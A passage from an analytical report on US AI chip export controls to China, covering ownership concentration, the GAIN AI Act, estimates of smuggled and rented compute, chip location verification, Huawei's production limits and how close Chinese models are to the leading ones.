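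The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the claim. Because chip production is concentrated, the US government can stop most large direct sales. Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent of the world's compute, which suggests that the controls have had an effect. But that figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, and it also reflects China's own choices, including its reluctance to approve the H200.

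### What concentrated ownership adds

Sastry and colleagues' argument concerns who makes the chips. A few companies also own most of them, which should make enforcement easier because BIS could in principle account for 71 per cent of the world's compute by checking five companies. All five are American and have large legal departments, and they would risk far more by breaking the rules than they could earn from one Chinese tenant.

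The risk of diversion is probably greatest among owners other than the hyperscalers. These include dozens of neoclouds and resellers, some of them new companies with few assets and little reputation to lose. BIS would learn little about these owners by checking the hyperscalers closely.

Hyperscalers are also harder to supervise because they have data centres in many countries and can move a customer's work between them in minutes. BIS has tried to deal with this by counting linked data centres as one. A company that provides a Chinese customer with 8 million TPP at each of two sites exceeds the limit if the sites share work and data as one system, because the total is 16 million, but not if the sites are separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for customers from embargoed countries apart from the rest. This separation may help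 companies comply in good faith, but it could also let a customer stay below the limit at many sites at once.

Rules that give large American companies easier terms can also increase concentration. A hyperscaler can now expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud cannot. The abandoned diffusion rule would similarly have let approved American cloud companies build widely abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of close allies. This would have made controls easier to enforce but put local competitors at a disadvantage.

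Large companies also have the means to influence the rules. Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the diffusion rule before the government dropped it, and Huang met Trump only days before the H20 reversal. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused either decision, since allied governments also objected to the diffusion rule and the administration was negotiating with China over trade. Nvidia's influence evidently has limits. After Huang's resignation in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in a form that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

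The big companies want different things from export controls. Nvidia gains when it can sell to more countries, while hyperscalers compete for a limited supply of chips and can gain when the government restricts foreign buyers.

### The GAIN AI Act

This conflict became public in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have required chip designers to offer their chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or another embargoed country. To get an export licence, a designer would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, and Nvidia opposed it.

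The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence budget law in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Bills introduced in that Congress lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first. BIS already imposes a similar condition in its H200 policy, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. The administration can drop that condition without Congress, which it couldn't do if the condition were law.

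Supporters of a priority rule argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait for chips while companies in a rival country receive them. The rule would help most if Chinese customers were buying heavily. Suppose Nvidia can supply 85 chips, and American customers want 80 while Chinese customers want 20. If the Chinese orders are filled first, American customers get 65 chips. With priority, they get all 80, and Chinese customers get five.

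Nvidia replied that it does not deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition. Current sales figures support the first point. Redirecting every H200 now going to China to American buyers would shift less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre supply, and customers' forecasts in August exceeded the company's expected supply by far more than that. China's share would be larger if its government allowed imports up to the 50 per cent cap.

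During a shortage, a strict ban on backlogs would also work much like a ban on exports to China, because some American customer is always waiting. Some supporters may have wanted that result, but it would be more honest to legislate for it directly. Priority for American buyers would also not necessarily help the start-ups and universities that its supporters mention, because nothing in it would move them ahead of the hyperscalers in Nvidia's queue.

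## How restricted buyers still obtain computing power

Chinese companies, the main target of US export controls, owned a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, which probably gave them access to at least as much again.

### What the count of China's chips includes

Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips held by companies based in mainland China, not those belonging to the Chinese government. It includes the Nvidia models designed to fit US limits (the A800, H800 and H20), a similar AMD chip, the Nvidia A100s that Chinese customers bought before the first controls, and every Huawei Ascend. Epoch AI puts official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e, so most of the other 600,000 or more must have come from Huawei. The estimate is somewhat too low because Epoch AI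 tracks only the five largest chip designers, which leaves out Cambricon and the smaller Chinese designers.

An official Chinese figure allows a rough check of this estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official national total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at that precision, so the forecast equals roughly 1.05 million H100 equivalents. This is close to the estimate, though it is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

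Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates that about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Including these chips brings China's estimated total to around 1.7 million H100e, between 8 and 9 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method, based on customs records and Chinese production data, and similarly finds that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, regardless of who owns it.

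Rented chips raise the total further. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100 equivalents of owned, smuggled and rented compute. A colleague got 2.8 million by adding up the work China's AI industry does instead of its chips. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, but ChinaTalk says both could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

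### Buying ahead of the rules and within them

Buyers keep the chips they already have when export controls take effect, so a buyer who expects a new rule has reason to order early. Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 per cent of Nvidia's A100s before the October 2022 controls. Nobody has separated panic buying from ordinary demand in those sales.

In the clearest case of stockpiling, Chinese firms collected about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips, before accounting for manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

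Lower-grade chips that the rules allowed have supplied more compute than their rated speed suggests. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as equivalent to 220,000 H100s, which implies about 1.5 million chips, since each H20 has only 15 per cent of an H100's rated speed. But an H20 is faster than an H100 at work limited by memory speed, so for that work the imported chips can do at least as much as the same number of H100s.

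Very few H200s have been sold to China, but the chip could matter more if both governments allowed more sales. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January policy could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would roughly double China's official stock. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, but that is three times IFP's upper estimate of what the policy allows.

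### How much smuggling there has been

The usual starting point for estimates of chip smuggling into China is a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into the country in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI built a new one.

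| Estimate, in H100e (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch AI uses CNAS's assumptions of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. A middle value from each range, 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips per seller, gives a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Because the ranges are so wide, this estimate could easily be several times too high or too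 low.

Epoch AI's second method adds up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Its central assumption is that these cases represent a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the true total at 1.1 million. But some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. After allowing for both, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000, compared with 700,000 from the count of sellers. It then combines the two estimates.

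Two unproven cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports, it imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could later locate at the cloud company's sites. Malaysia's prime minister said in November that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, while his trade ministry said it had not cleared the company (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By comparison, one case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

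Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the same compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't establish how much there was, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips. Seizures have been far smaller. Malaysian officials stopped a $12.2 million shipment in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

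None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thinks that the breaking up of several large operations may have reduced the flow.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle's cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is almost half of the world's compute and can't be close to the truth, since it would leave the cloud companies little for their own products and other customers. According to the post, no provider is known to share its figures with the public or the US government.

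ChinaTalk's total suggests that the amount of rented computing power is near the lower bound. Subtracting the 1.7 million H100e that China owned or had smuggled in leaves about 1 million H100e for rented chips, although the two organisations' estimates may not be exactly comparable.

Malaysia is probably an important source of computing power for Chinese buyers. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half held only Blackwell chips, at the density of Oracle's site in Abilene, it would provide about 600,000 H100e. The real figure must be lower, because many of those buildings hold older chips or ordinary servers. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their business, but Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose who uses them.

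#### Why rental is hard to control

Export law was written for goods that cross a border. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, only data crosses the border, while the chips stay with the owner and in the country that BIS approved. To control the rental, officials have to either predict at the time of sale whom the owner will serve for years afterwards or keep monitoring the owner after delivery. A customer can also rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and the provider usually can't see what a customer's programs do.

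Compute is also easy to divide. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100e limits how fast a company can compute, but not how much it computes over time. In about five months, a company just below the threshold could do as much computing as DeepSeek used to train V3.

One advantage of rental for the US government is that a cloud company can cut off a tenant the day a rule changes, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. That is a good argument for allowing rental under supervision, so long as providers know their customers and tell the government about them.

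#### Proposals on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its November rule brings remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. The expected restrictions affected investment before BIS published them. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, and expected delays of up to six months.

BIS can withdraw its own rule, so some members of Congress want a law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS, describes a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. Voluntary reports would help when honest providers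 notice something suspicious, but they would reveal little about providers that choose not to ask questions. Both bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the GAIN AI Act.

#### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling instead. It would require exporters to build a way of verifying location into controlled chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

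greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the chip can look nearer only if someone has stolen the secret key that identifies it. A late response is therefore a reason to inspect the site, but it doesn't prove that the chip has been moved.

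Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. Making it compulsory could reduce sales, because Chinese regulators cited American calls for tracking when they questioned Nvidia about the H20's security. It also would not stop restricted buyers from renting computing power, because the rented chips stay in permitted locations.

### What China can make for itself

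Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. That is a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they provide 880,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is currently the main limit. The table shows which memory Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chips to use. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100, as Epoch AI does, and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C.

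| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Over 40 per cent of the year's output, measured in computing power, depends on foreign memory. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's output. The memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects that if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, it will reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

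The other limit is the processor. US and Dutch controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. A designer can compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the yield) is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone processor and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.0026 defects per mm². At that rate, only 18 per cent of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400 mm² dies in the newer 950. That is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. SMIC's actual defect rate is secret. Huawei avoided much of the problem with the 910C by using dies from TSMC. It bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company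 in 2024.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 864 at Abilene. The site has 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

Software is a further obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to return to Nvidia. Chinese chips now run some popular models and are starting to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. By Epoch AI's ratings, such a cluster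 would have 25,000 to 40,000 H100e of computing power.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have reduced the number of advanced chips in China, though by how much depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If Chinese customers had kept the 10 to 20 per cent share they had of A100 sales, they would have owned 1.3 to 2.6 million. They had about 1.1 million, including smuggled chips, so the controls may have reduced their Nvidia compute by a fifth to three-fifths. Some of that shortfall is due to China's own decision to discourage purchases of the H20.

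Prices also suggest that the controls are effective. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei's chips were an equal substitute. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

The shortage is probably getting worse in relative terms. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's stock of compute, but Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's alone, and so an even smaller share of all the compute made this year. These production figures don't support a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. But CFR exaggerates the gap when it says that even a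 hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

#### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together had only about one and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone, even including rented chips. Yet in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading closed models.

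Opponents of the controls can argue that the policy has failed because scarcity led Chinese developers to do more with each chip and gave them a reason to build the domestic industry that the controls were meant to hold back. Hugging Face links the shortage to the rise of efficient open-weight models. But Chinese companies would have wanted efficient models anyway, and the Chinese government was supporting domestic chips long before 2022.

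Supporters reply that one good model is a poor measure of a country's computing power. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 were about 0.1 per cent of China's present stock. A country with far less compute can therefore still concentrate enough to train a strong model, but it will have more trouble running thousands of experiments and serving hundreds of millions of users. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That fits this explanation, though lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China could also explain much of the difference.

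Following also takes less computing power than leading. A developer that is a few months behind can copy proven methods and train its model on the answers of a stronger one, as American labs have accused Chinese competitors of doing. The lag could therefore stay short even as the gap in chips widened, so a short lag would be weak evidence that China could take the lead.

A fourth possibility is that Chinese labs keep up because they can get around the controls. If a lab trained its best model on rented or smuggled Blackwells, the short lag is a reason to enforce the controls better rather than abandon them. Developers rarely say where they trained a model, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

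The evidence best supports the view that training one model needs only a small part of a country's compute, because the arithmetic holds however many chips are smuggled, but it does not rule out the other views. The November rule will provide a partial test when it begins to apply to existing tenants in February 2027. If Chinese labs have depended on rented chips, their models should fall further behind over the following year, unless Huawei chips, licensed H200s or smuggled chips make up for the lost compute.
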